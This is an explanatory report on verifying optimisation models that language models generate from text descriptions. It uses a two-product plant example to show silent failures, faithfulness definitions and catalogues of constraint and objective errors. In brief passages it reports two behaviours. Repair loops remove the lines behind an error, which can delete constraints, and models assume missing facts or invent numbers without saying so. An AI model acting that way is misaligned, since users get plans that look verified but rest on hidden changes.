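# Checking optimisation models that a language model writes from a plain-language description

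## Optimisation models and how a language model writes one

An optimisation model is a mathematical description of a decision, such as how many units of each product to make, which warehouse should supply which shop, or who should work which shift. Decision variables are the quantities to choose, constraints are the rules a plan must obey, and the objective is the number to maximise or minimise, usually a profit or a cost. A program called a solver then finds the best plan that the constraints allow. These models belong to the field of operations research, and companies use them in logistics, manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance.

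Brucato, Kholodkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decisionhouse* that good tools exist for fetching the data, calling the solver and passing on the result, but that writing the formulation (the variables, objective and constraints) is still difficult. Specialists have mostly done this work. Udell (2024), in *AI and the future of optimization modeling*, notes that 81% of commercial users of Gurobi, a widely used solver, hold an advanced degree, and cites this as the reason so few organisations use optimisation.

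Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the formulation from a plain-language description. The solver then proves that its plan is the best one for that formulation, but not that the formulation describes the right problem. A wrong formulation can run without errors and return an "optimal" plan, which is a silent failure.

### A plant with two products

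One small problem is enough to show all the parts of an optimisation model. It comes from *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025), and this report adds one rule, the contract.

A plant makes gearbox housings and mounting brackets. Each housing and each bracket needs one hour of inspection, and the inspection benches have eight hours a day. A housing takes two hours on the machines and a bracket takes one, and the machines have ten hours a day. A housing earns $120 and a bracket $90. Under a contract, the plant must deliver at least one housing a day. How many of each should it make?

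Let x be the number of housings a day and y the number of brackets. The model is then:

```
maximise    120x + 90y
subject to    x +  y  ≤  8     (inspection hours)
             2x +  y  ≤ 10     (machining hours)
              x       ≥  1     (contract)
                   y  ≥  0
```

A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. Making three housings and four brackets is feasible because it uses seven inspection hours and ten machining hours. Making four of each is infeasible because it needs twelve machining hours. On a graph, the feasible plans form a four-sided region. Profit changes at a constant rate in any direction, so no point in the region gives more profit than the best corner, and comparing the four corners is enough to find the most profitable plan.

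| Plan (x, y) | Inspection hours (of 8) | Machining hours (of 10) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | $120 |
| (1, 7) | 8 | 9 | $750 |
| (2, 6) | 8 | 10 | $780 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 10 | $600 |

The best plan is to make two housings and six brackets. The objective at this plan is 780, which is called the optimal value. Inspection and machining are binding constraints, meaning the best plan meets them exactly. The contract constraint is slack because the plan makes two housings and the contract requires only one.

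The model can also be used to calculate how much more the plant would earn if a binding constraint were relaxed. With a ninth hour of inspection, the best plan becomes (1, 8), worth $840. The plant makes one fewer housing, which frees two machining hours, and uses them to make two more brackets. It loses $120 and gains $180, so the extra inspection hour is worth $60. An eleventh machining hour moves the best plan to (3, 5), worth $810, so that hour is worth $30. Modellers call these figures shadow prices, and each holds only over a range. The $60 applies while the plant has between five and nine inspection hours. A tenth hour would be worth nothing, because (1, 8) already uses all the machining hours and the contract requires at least one housing.

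### What a solver proves

The shadow prices also give a proof that no plan earns more than $780. Multiplying the inspection constraint by 60 and the machining constraint by 30, then adding them, gives 120x + 90y ≤ 60 × 8 + 30 × 10 = 780. The left side is the profit, and every feasible plan satisfies both constraints, so no feasible plan can earn more. Solvers find such multipliers by solving a companion problem called the dual model. For the plant without its contract, the dual is to minimise 8u₁ + 10u₂ subject to u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 120 and u₁ + u₂ ≥ 90, with neither variable negative. Its solution is u₁ = 60 and u₂ = 30, and its optimal value is again 780.

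The plant model is a linear program, or LP, because its objective and constraints are all sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Many decisions need whole-number answers, such as how many lorries to send or warehouses to open. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, has the same linear form but requires some variables to be whole numbers. A MILP minimises or maximises Σ cⱼxⱼ subject to constraints of the form Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≤, = or ≥ bᵢ, with upper and lower limits on each xⱼ and a list of the xⱼ that must be whole.

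The LP answer for the plant is in whole numbers, but if machining capacity is cut to 9.5 hours, the best LP plan becomes 1.5 housings and 6.5 brackets, which earns $765. Rounding this plan is unreliable. Writing each plan as (housings, brackets), (2, 7) breaks both limits, (2, 6) breaks the machining limit, and (1, 6) is feasible but earns only $660. Rounding to (1, 7) gives a feasible plan that earns $750, but rounding alone cannot show that no other whole-number plan earns more. A MILP solver can show this by splitting the problem into two cases. If the plant makes at most one housing, the best plan is (1, 7). If it makes at least two, it can earn no more than $735, even if fractional brackets are allowed, so (1, 7) is optimal. Industrial MILPs can need an enormous number of such splits, and a solver may reach its time limit before finishing. It then returns the best plan found so far and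 a bound on how much better any other plan could be.

When a solver reports "optimal", it has proved, up to small numerical tolerances, that its solution is the best one for the constraints and objective it was given. It can also report that a model is infeasible (no plan satisfies all the constraints) or unbounded (the objective can grow without limit). Either result often points to a mistake in the model, but many mistakes produce neither. If the plant model omits the inspection constraint, for example, the solver returns (1, 8) with an objective value of $840 and a valid proof of optimality, even though that plan needs nine inspection hours and the plant has only eight.

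### From a written description to a plan

*OptiMUS-0.3* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that breaks the work into a fixed sequence of requests to a language model. A general assistant goes through much the same stages, though it may cover several in a single reply. Each stage can introduce its own kind of error.

The language model starts by extracting the quantities and rules from the text. In the plant example these are the two profits, the hours per unit, the two capacities and the contract. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues report that language models at this stage confuse known quantities with unknown ones, overlook some, or get their dimensions wrong, for instance by recording one capacity when the plant has one for each machine. The models also list the same rule twice in different words. Missing a rule is the most serious mistake, because no later stage of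 OptiMUS can add a constraint. On the harder test problems, most of the system's failures arose during this extraction stage.

In large problems, the numbers are stored in files and the model refers to them by symbols, such as hours[i] for product i instead of 2 and 1. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) calls this an abstract model, while a concrete model has the numbers written in. Abstract models are far more practical, but they allow another kind of error, because a correct formula can use data from the wrong column.

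The language model must then choose the variables. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues give the example of a salesman who must visit every city by the shortest route. The optimisation model needs a yes-or-no variable for each link between two cities ("does the route use this road?"), but a language model may instead create one for each city ("is it visited?"). Every route visits every city, so the city variables have the same values for short and long routes, and no formulas that use only those variables can identify the shortest one.

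Then the language model writes the objective and constraints as formulas. It can reverse an inequality sign or put a number with the wrong variable. If it swaps the two machining coefficients in the plant model, so that the constraint is x + 2y ≤ 10, the best plan becomes eight housings and no brackets, at $960. That plan would need sixteen machine hours, but only ten are available.

After writing the formulas, the language model writes code, usually Python that calls a solver's library. Some errors are harmless because they stop the program at once, such as calling a function that does not exist or indexing past the end of a table. Udell's list of subtler errors includes code that runs but ignores some constraints, and a variable whose name implies a property that no constraint enforces, such as one named AbsPrice that does not equal the absolute value of the price.

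The system then runs the solver, and if the program crashes, it sends the error message back to the language model for repair. OptiMUS solved 73.7% of the harder problems with this loop and 26.7% without it. But repair can also introduce mistakes, because the quickest way to remove an error is to delete the lines that cause it, and those lines may contain a constraint. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues therefore do not rank systems by how rarely their code crashes.

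The last step is to turn the solver's numbers back into a plan. Here an assistant can attach a value to the wrong product, or present the best plan found before a time limit as a proven optimum. To guard against altered results, Gurobi's connection to outside assistants writes result files straight to the user's disk. The company explains in its manual that passing them through the assistant would risk "paraphrasing or altering the content" (Gurobi, 2026).

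Two groups have traced failures on realistic tasks back to the stage where they began. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, put 54.8% of failed attempts on the modelling side, a category that takes in missed operating rules as well as models too large or brittle to yield a plan. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-License*, sorted errors into eight origins:

- understanding the problem
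- mapping the data
- representing the decision
- fixed constraints
- changes over time
- uncertainty
- the objective
- implementation

Implementation errors were the largest category for only two of the eleven language models tested. This explains much of what follows, because crashes and error messages mostly expose implementation errors.

### A short history

Research on the task took shape with the NL4Opt competition, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest's 1,101 short word problems, all of them LPs, from fields such as sales, investment and transport. One task was to tag the parts of each text (limits, variables, the name of the objective), and the other was to produce the formulation from the tagged text. The winning teams used modest-sized language models they had trained for these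 tasks. After the contest the organisers gave the untagged problems to ChatGPT, which had no special training. It got 92.7% of the objectives and constraints right, compared with 89.9% for the winner of the formulation task. Its most common mistake was a wrong coefficient in a constraint. The organisers cautioned that their problems were simpler than real ones.

From 2023, researchers built systems around general language models. The first version of OptiMUS had the language model write tests for its own code, which the user then revised. The second version used a team of cooperating agents, as did a rival system, Chain-of-Experts. The third returned to a fixed sequence of steps because AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues had found that the agents' freedom caused errors that outweighed its benefits.

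Other groups trained language models specifically to write optimisation models, including ORLM and LLMOPT in 2024. Real descriptions paired with trusted optimisation models are scarce and expensive, so these groups generated their training data. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* explains one method, which is to vary an existing problem and have a language model formulate the new version. The answers become less trustworthy as the problems get harder. The other method is to start with a working optimisation model and generate a description to match, which at least guarantees that the solver can handle the optimisation model.

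### Use in 2026

Gurobi (2025) surveyed commercial users of optimisation and found that only 6% combined it with generative AI, while 24% were experimenting and 30% were interested but had not started. The tools have changed a lot since, and an assistant can now call a solver directly, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside programs. Szeider's *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* describes an early link of this kind, for logic and constraint solvers. Gurobi released its Modeler to all users in October 2026. It questions the user about the business problem, one point at a time, and writes a specification with numbered constraints and test scenarios. It then generates the code and tests from the specification, and stops to consult the user if the specification, code and tests contradict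 one another. Gurobi still tells users in the terms of service to verify any output independently before relying on it.

General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do the whole job without a specialised system. Wang and colleagues gave them the original documents from paid consulting projects and a simulated client to question. The best language models already perform very well when the problem is fully specified. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a single untuned prompt for problems in inventory control, queueing and product assortment, and it matched or beat the best existing method on almost every instance. Most of the language models that Wang and colleagues tested made more of their errors in formulating the right problem from business requirements than in solving a specified one.

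ojAlgo's *Solve Optimisation Models from Your AI Assistant* (2026), which announces a free solver that Claude, Codex and other assistants can call, gives an everyday example. A workshop makes chairs (profit 45, two machine hours each) and tables (profit 80, five machine hours each). It has 400 machine hours and can sell at most 100 chairs and 40 tables. The assistant writes the model, calls the solver and receives the status OPTIMAL, with 100 chairs, 40 tables and a profit of 7,700. This answer is correct, but the plan uses exactly 400 machine hours, so the assistant would have received the same status, plan and profit if it had left out the machine-hours constraint. With fewer than 400 hours available, the model without that constraint would return a plan the workshop could not carry out.

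## What it means for a model to be faithful

People call a generated optimisation model "correct" when its code runs, when the solver finds a plan, when the optimal value matches a known answer, or when the model describes the problem completely. The plant example shows how much these properties differ. The model from the previous section is the reference model, meaning one already trusted as correct, and a language model's attempts go wrong in different ways.

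### From running code to the best plan

Code can run and still produce a model that allows no plan. If the language model swaps the contract's 1 with the inspection benches' 8, the constraints become x + y ≤ 1 and x ≥ 8. No plan satisfies both, so the solver reports that the model is infeasible.

A model that allows a feasible plan can still have the wrong optimal value. Leaving out the inspection constraint, as before, gives $840 instead of $780. On retail inventory problems with many interacting constraints, *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that as many as 91.1% of generated programs returned a feasible plan while only 0.5% had the right formulation. In *ModelEquivBench*, Zhu and Xu (2026) gave three language models 173 problems, each in two wordings. The language models produced 334, 156 and 196 usable optimisation models, and exact arithmetic proved that 49, 35 and 25 of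 these differed from the reference model in at least one respect. These figures are only a rough count of errors, because they leave out the many comparisons that the checking program could not settle and can include harmless differences, such as a profit in another currency.

An optimal value of 780 is better evidence. Most benchmarks rely on value matching, which accepts a generated model if its optimal value equals a recorded answer. But two mistakes can cancel out. For example, the language model might write seven inspection hours instead of eight and twelve machining hours instead of ten. By the shadow prices in the previous section, the lost inspection hour lowers the optimal value by $60, and the two extra machining hours raise it by $30 each. The optimal value is still $780, but the plan is now (5, 2), which needs twelve machining hours in a plant that has ten.

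Comparing the plans themselves would expose this error. The comparison has to include every optimal plan, because several plans can tie for best. If housings and brackets both earned $90, then (1, 7), (2, 6) and every point between them would earn $720, so two solvers could return different plans from the same correct model.

A model can be wrong even when its best plans are exactly right. If the language model omits the contract, the solver still returns (2, 6), because the most profitable plan includes two housings anyway. But if the profit on a housing falls to $80, the reference model gives (1, 7), worth $710, while the model without the contract gives (0, 8), worth $720, which breaks the contract. Zadorojniy and colleagues make the same point by changing the profits to $140 and $60. The best plan is then five housings and no brackets, which leaves three inspection hours unused, so a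 mistake in the inspection constraint can go unnoticed. At $120 and $90, the same mistake changes the answer.

### The same plans and the same ranking, for all data

A model that allows the same plans as the reference model, and ranks them in the same order, has the same best plans. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026) prove this in *SOVER*. If one model allows nothing better than a given plan, the other can't either, because it allows the same plans in the same order. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a plant model that minimises profit by mistake allows exactly the right plans but ranks them in reverse, so it returns (1, 0), worth $120.

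The two conditions must also hold when the numbers change, because companies reuse their models. Suppose the language model writes the inspection rule as "total units ≤ inspection hours" and leaves out the hours each unit needs. Every unit needs one hour today, so the formula allows the same plans as the correct one. If a housing later needs two hours of inspection, the best plan becomes (1, 6), worth $660, but the faulty formula still gives (2, 6), which needs ten hours.

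In *FLARE*, Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in published work. A system called EvoCut uses language models to propose cuts, which are extra constraints that speed up a solver and should not exclude any whole-number plan. For the travelling salesman's problem, one proposed cut forbade any loop of three cities that included the first city. This is safe with four or more cities, because a loop of three is not a complete tour, but with only three cities it excludes every tour. EvoCut had tested its cuts on particular data, and Robbins and colleagues found five that were invalid in general.

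A faithful model can now have an exact definition. A generated model M′ is faithful to a reference model M if the following holds:

```
for every data set:
    M′ allows a plan  ⇔  M allows it
    for any two allowed plans a and b:
        M′ ranks a at least as high as b  ⇔  M does
```

Two models of the same problem may describe a plan with different variables. One standard model of the travelling salesman problem has only a yes-or-no variable for each link between cities. Another adds a number for each city's position in the tour, which prevents the route from splitting into separate loops. The modeller adds these numbers only to rule out such loops, so a comparison of the two models should ignore them and look at the routes.

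Robbins and colleagues require every allowed plan of M to translate into an allowed plan of M′, and every allowed plan of M′ to translate back. A strictly increasing function must also turn the objective of one model into that of the other, so that better plans stay better. Because even bad plans need a translation, this standard may reject a model that leaves out plans that could never be best, which modellers sometimes do deliberately to save solving time. The strict standard is still safer for a model that people will keep editing, since a plan that could never be best today may become the best after someone adds a constraint.

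*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) defines a kind of faithfulness that requires only the description, not a reference model. It treats the description as covering a family of problems, in which each number in the text is a slot with a role, such as a capacity, a requirement, a cost or a rate of use. A model is "role-faithful" if it maximises or minimises as the text asks and each number appears only where its role allows. The plant's eight inspection hours, for example, may appear only as the upper limit of one constraint. This is weaker than full faithfulness, because a model with an invented rule that contains none of the text's numbers, such as x ≥ y, can still be role-faithful. To exclude invented rules, the paper also defines a stronger version, which compares the plans the model allows with those allowed by a complete trusted formulation.

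### Four hard cases

Some changes to the plant model look serious but are harmless, and others are the reverse. The table compares the results of four such changes with the original model's result.

| Change to the plant model | Optimal value 780? | Best plan (2, 6)? | Same plans and ranking today? | Same for all data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits in a currency worth a tenth of a dollar | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
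| Extra constraint y ≤ 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dual model | Yes | After a further calculation | No | No |
| Whole units only | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The change of currency turns the objective into 1200x + 900y and the optimal value into 7,800. The model is still faithful, but it fails value matching. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number never changes the ranking of plans, and neither does adding a constant. The properties in this section are therefore not perfectly ordered by strictness, since a model can satisfy the strictest definition and still fail value matching. Zhu and Xu report each property separately instead of giving one verdict. Readers of the result still need to know the currency, because the shadow prices change too and an extra inspection hour now appears to be worth 600. Converting only one of the two profits is an error. With housings in dollars and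 brackets in cents, the objective is 120x + 9000y, and the best plan becomes (1, 7).

The constraint y ≤ 8 is redundant, meaning that it excludes no plan that the other constraints allow. The contract takes one of the eight inspection hours, so the plant can never make more than seven brackets. But if both capacities grow to twelve hours, y ≤ 8 changes the best plan from (1, 10), worth $1,020, to (2, 8), worth $960. Stating the inspection rule a second time in half-hours, as 2x + 2y ≤ 16, is harmless as long as both versions take their numbers from the same data. A constraint can also be slack at the best plan without being redundant. The contract is an example, because without it the model would allow plans with no housings.

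The dual model is the hardest of the four. Zadorojniy and colleagues count it as an equivalent model of the plant. Its solution gives the two shadow prices but not the numbers of housings and brackets, so the plan has to be worked out from the prices. Because both prices are positive, the earlier proof that no plan earns more than $780 also shows that a plan earns $780 only if it uses all eight inspection hours and all ten machining hours. Solving x + y = 8 and 2x + y = 10 gives two housings and six brackets.

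Whether the dual model is then "correct" depends on the definition. Robbins and colleagues discuss an older definition by Audet and colleagues, which requires only that every best solution of the new model can be turned into a best solution of the old one in a reasonable (polynomial) time. The dual meets this definition, but for a linear program almost anything would, because polynomial time is long enough to ignore the new model and solve the old one from scratch. Robbins and colleagues therefore use both definitions only for problems that are hard to solve. Their own two-way translation would rule out the dual, because the total of the dual's prices has no upper limit, while even the worst plan in the plant earns something, so no increasing function can match the two objectives. It seems best to regard the dual as a valid step in calculating the answer, and to call the result faithful only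 when it includes the step that recovers the plan.

Requiring whole units doesn't change today's answer, but it would with 9.5 machining hours. As the previous section showed, the model that allows fractions then gives 1.5 housings and 6.5 brackets, while the one that requires whole units gives one housing and seven brackets. Lian and colleagues tell the language model to settle such questions by thinking about the physical objects, with the example "can you order 2.7 pallets?" That works for pallets but is less clear for housings, because 1.5 a day could mean three every two days, which is a sensible plan for a plant that runs all week. The description gives both products per day and doesn't settle which model is faithful.

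### Silent failure

Lian and colleagues call a failure silent when the code runs without error and returns a plan that the solver accepts as feasible, but the model's allowed plans and objective do not match the intended ones. The definition used here also requires the solver to report the plan as optimal. A model that returns "infeasible" for a problem that has a solution is wrong, but the failure is not silent, because the user can see that something has gone wrong.

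The definition applies to the model, not to the plan it returns. The plant model without its contract is already a silent failure, even though it returns the right plan and profit today. Nobody loses money until the profit on housings falls, and by then the plant may have used the model for months and come to trust it. A check of today's plan alone cannot find this kind of failure, however careful it is.

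Lian and colleagues ask that a model include the constraints "specified" in the description and match the "intended" formulation. The two are the same for a well-written textbook problem, but in a company they often differ.

### Faithful to the text, or to the decision

Suppose the plant's contract requires five housings every Monday, but the manager, describing it from memory, wrote "at least one a day". A model with x ≥ 1 is faithful to the text but wrong for the plant. A model can also be wrong because the manager left out an implicit constraint, a rule so familiar that nobody thinks to write it down.

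Operations researchers debated what makes a model faithful long before language models, using the terms verification and validation. *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models* (Sargent, 1996) separates the two. In an earlier tutorial, Sargent distinguishes the real system or problem, the conceptual model (a mathematical, logical or verbal account of it) and the computerised model that implements this account. Verification means checking whether the program correctly implements the conceptual model. Validation means checking whether the conceptual model and the program's results are good enough for the problem at hand. Sargent treats the validity of the data as a further question. A model can have correct formulas but outdated data, such as last year's machine hours.

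When Gass wrote *Decision-Aiding Models* (1983), analysts were applying methods from factories and transport to public policy, and both they and their clients doubted that the methods were adequate for it. Landry, Malouin and Oral (1983), in *Model validation in operations research*, argued that analysts should validate at every stage, from the problem situation through the conceptual and formal models to the recommendations, instead of waiting until the end. Oral and Kettani (1993) drew the managerial situation, the conceptual model, the formal model and the decision as the four corners of a tetrahedron and assigned different kinds of validation to its faces.

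In these terms, checking a generated model against its description is mostly verification, because the check takes the description as given. Zadorojniy and colleagues call their own check of this kind "validation", and much of the recent literature uses the two words loosely. The distinction matters more now than it did in 1983, when the analyst who wrote the model had typically also spoken to the manager and visited the plant, and could notice that the written brief was wrong. A language model may have only the brief, and if it reproduces a mistaken brief perfectly, the result will pass every check against the text.

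Validation is never finished in the way a proof is. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, quotes the view that validity "divorced from purpose, has no useful meaning". The plant model, for example, may be good enough for deciding whether to buy a third inspection bench but useless for scheduling Tuesday's work, because it doesn't represent the order in which jobs run. Sterman also agrees with Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, that any supposedly objective validation procedure ultimately depends on someone's judgement that the procedure is acceptable.

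### Descriptions with more than one reading

Faithfulness to the text is the more modest goal, but an ambiguous description can have more than one faithful model. Suppose the plant's description also contained the sentence "Housings are sold with two brackets each." This could mean that the plant needs at least two brackets for every housing and can sell any others separately, so y ≥ 2x. The best plan is then still (2, 6), worth $780. It could also mean that the plant sells brackets only with housings, so y = 2x, and the best plan in whole units is (2, 4), worth $600. Both models are faithful to the sentence, but a benchmark that recorded 780 as the answer would mark the second one wrong because whoever wrote the answer key chose the first reading.

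Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, define a description as complete if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same formulation, that is, the same variables, objective and constraints. Their example of an incomplete description is one of a courier's route that omits whether the courier must return to the starting point. In a production problem, 15,000 available hours can only be an upper limit, so the description need not include that. A demand of 1,000 units is less clear, because the plant might have to meet it exactly or might be able to deliver some of it late.

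The definition depends heavily on which readings someone judges "plausible". It is also a little too strict. If the plant's text does not make clear whether the contracted housing earns the usual $120 or has already been paid for, the two possible objectives are 120x + 90y and 120(x − 1) + 90y. Their optimal values are 780 and 660, but they rank all plans identically, so the plant manager would not need to settle the question to get the right plan. It would be better to count two readings as different only if they allow different plans or rank them differently.

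Language models often fill such gaps without saying so. Ge and colleagues removed facts from 100 complete problems and let language models question a simulated user before modelling. They counted a silent assumption whenever the language model treated a missing fact as settled without asking. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the four they compared, made 0.42 such assumptions per problem when it could ask questions freely. Benchmarks have also contained such gaps by accident. *OptiMind* (2025) reports a problem whose stated goal was "minimizing costs and maximizing coverage area", two aims that conflict unless someone says how much coverage is worth. Another problem listed the cost of assigning an aircraft to two routes, followed by "and so on", and OpenAI's reasoning models invented plausible numbers for the rest. The researchers repaired both kinds of problem by hand, and in effect decided what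 the correct answer would be.

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, doubt that "correct" means anything without the person who wrote the description. They argue that when a description is ambiguous, incomplete or still changing, nobody can judge from the text whether a formulation captures what the person wants. In their case study, on start times for ten schools in San Francisco, the only fixed rule is that each school gets one of three start times, which leaves 59,049 possible schedules. Everything else, including the objective, is up to the decision-maker. They had language models play school principals and other stakeholders, each with a hidden scoring rule for schedules. An assistant found that stakeholder's highest-scoring schedule 65% of the time after a conversation, and 17% of the time after a single exchange in which the simulated person had tried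 to explain everything.

The result is strong evidence that a description written in one go leaves out much of what matters to its author. It also shows that an answer can still be judged correct when the description is ambiguous, since each simulated person had a definite scoring rule that the researchers could check the answer against. Correctness is harder to judge with real people. Drossman and colleagues note that decision-makers discover new requirements when they see concrete proposals, and in that case they may have no settled preference for the first model to be faithful to.

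Even so, a checker can find many errors from the text alone. A plant model that leaves out the contract or allows twelve machining hours is wrong on every reading of the description. But only the manager can say whether he meant y ≥ 2x or y = 2x, and he may not have thought about it until someone asks.

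## Missing constraints, wrong objectives and other modelling errors

A model that is wrong on every reading of its description has an error in its constraints, its objective, its variables or the code that passes it to the solver. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides language models' errors into these four families and 83 narrower types: 31 for constraints, 18 for objectives, 18 for variables and 16 for code. A wrong constraint changes which plans the model allows, so the solver may return a plan that the plant cannot carry out. A wrong objective does not change which plans are allowed, but it makes the solver choose a poor one.

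### Constraints

Leaving out a constraint keeps every feasible plan and may add others, so the optimal value can only look better or stay the same. In a model that minimises cost, "better" means cheaper. An invented constraint can only remove plans, so the optimal value gets worse or stays the same, and the model becomes infeasible if no plans remain. The table shows how seven errors affect the plant model, whose correct answer is (2, 6), worth $780.

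| Error | Written as | Plan returned | Reported profit | Trouble with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machining limit left out | nothing | (8, 0) | $960 | Needs 16 machining hours |
| Machining limit counts only housings | 2x ≤ 10 | (5, 3) | $870 | Needs 13 machining hours |
| Inspection limit reversed | x + y ≥ 8 | (1, 8) | $840 | Needs 9 inspection hours |
| Contract reversed | x ≤ 1 | (1, 7) | $750 | Earns $30 too little |
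| "At least one" turned into "exactly one" | x = 1 | (1, 7) | $750 | Earns $30 too little |
| Invented rule: equal numbers of each | x = y | (3⅓, 3⅓) | $700 | Earns $80 too little |
| Invented rule: at least six housings | x ≥ 6 | none | none | Model is infeasible |

Shadow prices limit how much the optimal value can improve when a model omits a constraint. The plan without the machining limit uses sixteen hours, six more than the plant has. The first extra hour is worth $30, and in a linear program later hours are never worth more than earlier ones, so the profit can rise by at most 6 × $30 = $180. In this example it rises by exactly $180. A slack constraint has a shadow price of zero, so leaving it out of a linear program doesn't change the optimal value.

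That last rule fails when the variables must be whole numbers. In the earlier example with 9.5 machining hours and whole units, the best plan, (1, 7), leaves half an hour unused. The machining limit therefore looks slack, but removing it raises the reported profit from $750 to $960.

Reversing a constraint often has the same effect as leaving it out. If the plant seems to earn more without the inspection limit, the new plan must need more than eight inspection hours, because otherwise the original model would have allowed it. That plan also satisfies the reversed limit, x + y ≥ 8, so the solver returns (1, 8) in both cases. Reversing a slack constraint has a different effect, because it rules out the correct plan. With the contract written as x ≤ 1, the plant gets a plan that it can carry out but that earns $30 a day less than the correct one, with no sign of an error.

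A constraint can also be present but too loose. Suppose the customer takes exactly three housings a day, so the best plan is (3, 4), worth $720. If the language model writes "at most three", the solver returns (2, 6) and the customer is one housing short. If it writes "at least three", the solver still returns (3, 4), which hides the error. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in its own system's output. The problem required a total investment of 200,000 yuan and the system wrote "at most 200,000", but the best plan spent all the money anyway, so the optimal value was right.

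*AlphaOPT* (2025) reports that language models also often make the opposite mistake, writing "at least" and "at most" rules as equalities. Writing the plant's inspection limit as x + y = 8 does not change the answer today, because the best plan uses all eight hours. But if available machining time falls to eight hours, no plan can both use all the inspection hours and meet the contract, so the faulty model becomes infeasible. The correct model returns (1, 6), worth $660.

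Sometimes a rule has the right form but covers the wrong things. Suppose the plant's ten machining hours are really three on a lathe and seven on a mill. A housing needs an hour on each, and a bracket needs an hour on the mill. With separate limits, the best plan is three housings and four brackets, worth $720. A model that pools the hours returns two housings and six brackets, which need eight hours on the mill when only seven are available. Pooling always loosens a model, because any plan that stays within each limit also stays within their total. Li and colleagues list many similar errors. A staffing rule may count all employees when only some are qualified for the task, and a maintenance rule may fix the total days of repair but allow them to be spread over the month when they should be consecutive.

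Language models sometimes add a constraint because it is standard in textbook problems. In one inventory problem that Zhou and colleagues tested, a company could leave demand unmet and deliver later, but the language model wrote a constraint that stock never falls below zero, which forbids late delivery.

A language model may also write a preference as a constraint, or a rule as a penalty in the objective. If a manager would like the numbers of housings and brackets to be close "as far as possible", the constraint x = y makes that preference mandatory and lowers profit by $80. A language model might also drop the inspection limit and instead subtract $50 from the profit for every inspection hour beyond eight. A ninth hour is worth $60, so the solver exceeds the limit, returns (1, 8) and reports $790. The penalty enforces the limit only if it is larger than the shadow price of an inspection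 hour, which can change when the data change.

### Objectives

If the objective is wrong but the constraints are correct, the plant can carry out whatever plan the solver returns. It loses the difference between the best plan's profit and the chosen plan's true profit. Here that is at most $660, because the best allowed plan earns $780 and the worst earns $120.

Many errors in the objective leave the optimal plan unchanged. Starting from (2, 6), the plant can give up one housing to make one more bracket, or give up two brackets to make one more housing. Neither change raises profit as long as a housing earns between one and two times as much as a bracket, and the true ratio is 1⅓. If the language model omits a packaging cost of $10 per unit, the ratio changes only slightly, so the plan stays the same but the reported profit is $80 too high.

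Larger errors push the ratio out of that range. Suppose the description gives prices and material costs instead of profits. Housings sell for $300 and use $180 of material, and brackets sell for $130 and use $40.

| Error | Objective written | Plan returned | Reported value | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material costs left out | 300x + 130y | (5, 0) | $1,500 | $600 |
| Material costs counted twice | −60x + 50y | (1, 7) | $290 | $750 |
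| The two profits swapped | 90x + 120y | (1, 7) | $930 | $750 |
| Machine use in place of profit | 2x + y | any from (2, 6) to (5, 0) | 10 hours | $600 to $780 |

The reported value is a poor indication of how much money an error loses. It is far too high for the plan that loses $180 a day and far too low for one that loses $30. Calculating the returned plan's profit by hand from the original figures reveals the first three errors at once.

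Double counting usually comes from summing over too many indices. Li and colleagues describe a warehouse model that charges for the total stock once per product, so with fifty products the holding cost is fifty times too high and the solver cuts stock too far. Their example of wrong units is an electricity bill that multiplies a price per kilowatt-hour by power in kilowatts and omits the length of the time slot. With half-hour slots, the model counts electricity at twice its cost, which distorts the trade-off with any other terms in the objective.

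The last row of the table is a stand-in, a quantity that resembles the real aim. Every plan from (2, 6) to (5, 0) keeps the machines busy for all ten hours, so the solver may return any of them. Li and colleagues describe a company making refrigerated deliveries that wants its longest route to be short so that nothing spoils, but the model minimises the total distance instead. That model would choose routes of 20 km and 70 km over two routes of 50 km. Sometimes the description itself gives the stand-in as the objective, and then the real aim can be learned only from the people involved or their past decisions.

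### Variables, numbers and code

A variable of the wrong type changes the set of allowed plans, so its effect follows the rule for constraints. Suppose the plant can rent a second machine for $250 a day, which adds ten machining hours. Only six of them are useful, because inspection then limits the plant to eight housings. Those six hours are worth only $180, so the plant shouldn't rent. If the variable for renting can take fractions, the solver rents six-tenths of a machine for $150, plans eight housings and reports $810. Conversely, forcing a divisible quantity, such as the weight of an ingredient in a blend, into whole numbers makes the answer worse or leaves it unchanged.

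Putting a number in the wrong place can raise or lower the reported profit. If the language model swaps the two capacities, giving the plant ten inspection hours and eight machining hours, the inspection limit is too loose and the machining limit too tight. The tight machining limit has the larger effect, so the reported profit falls to $660, with the plan (1, 6). Swapping the two machining coefficients, as shown earlier, raises the reported profit instead.

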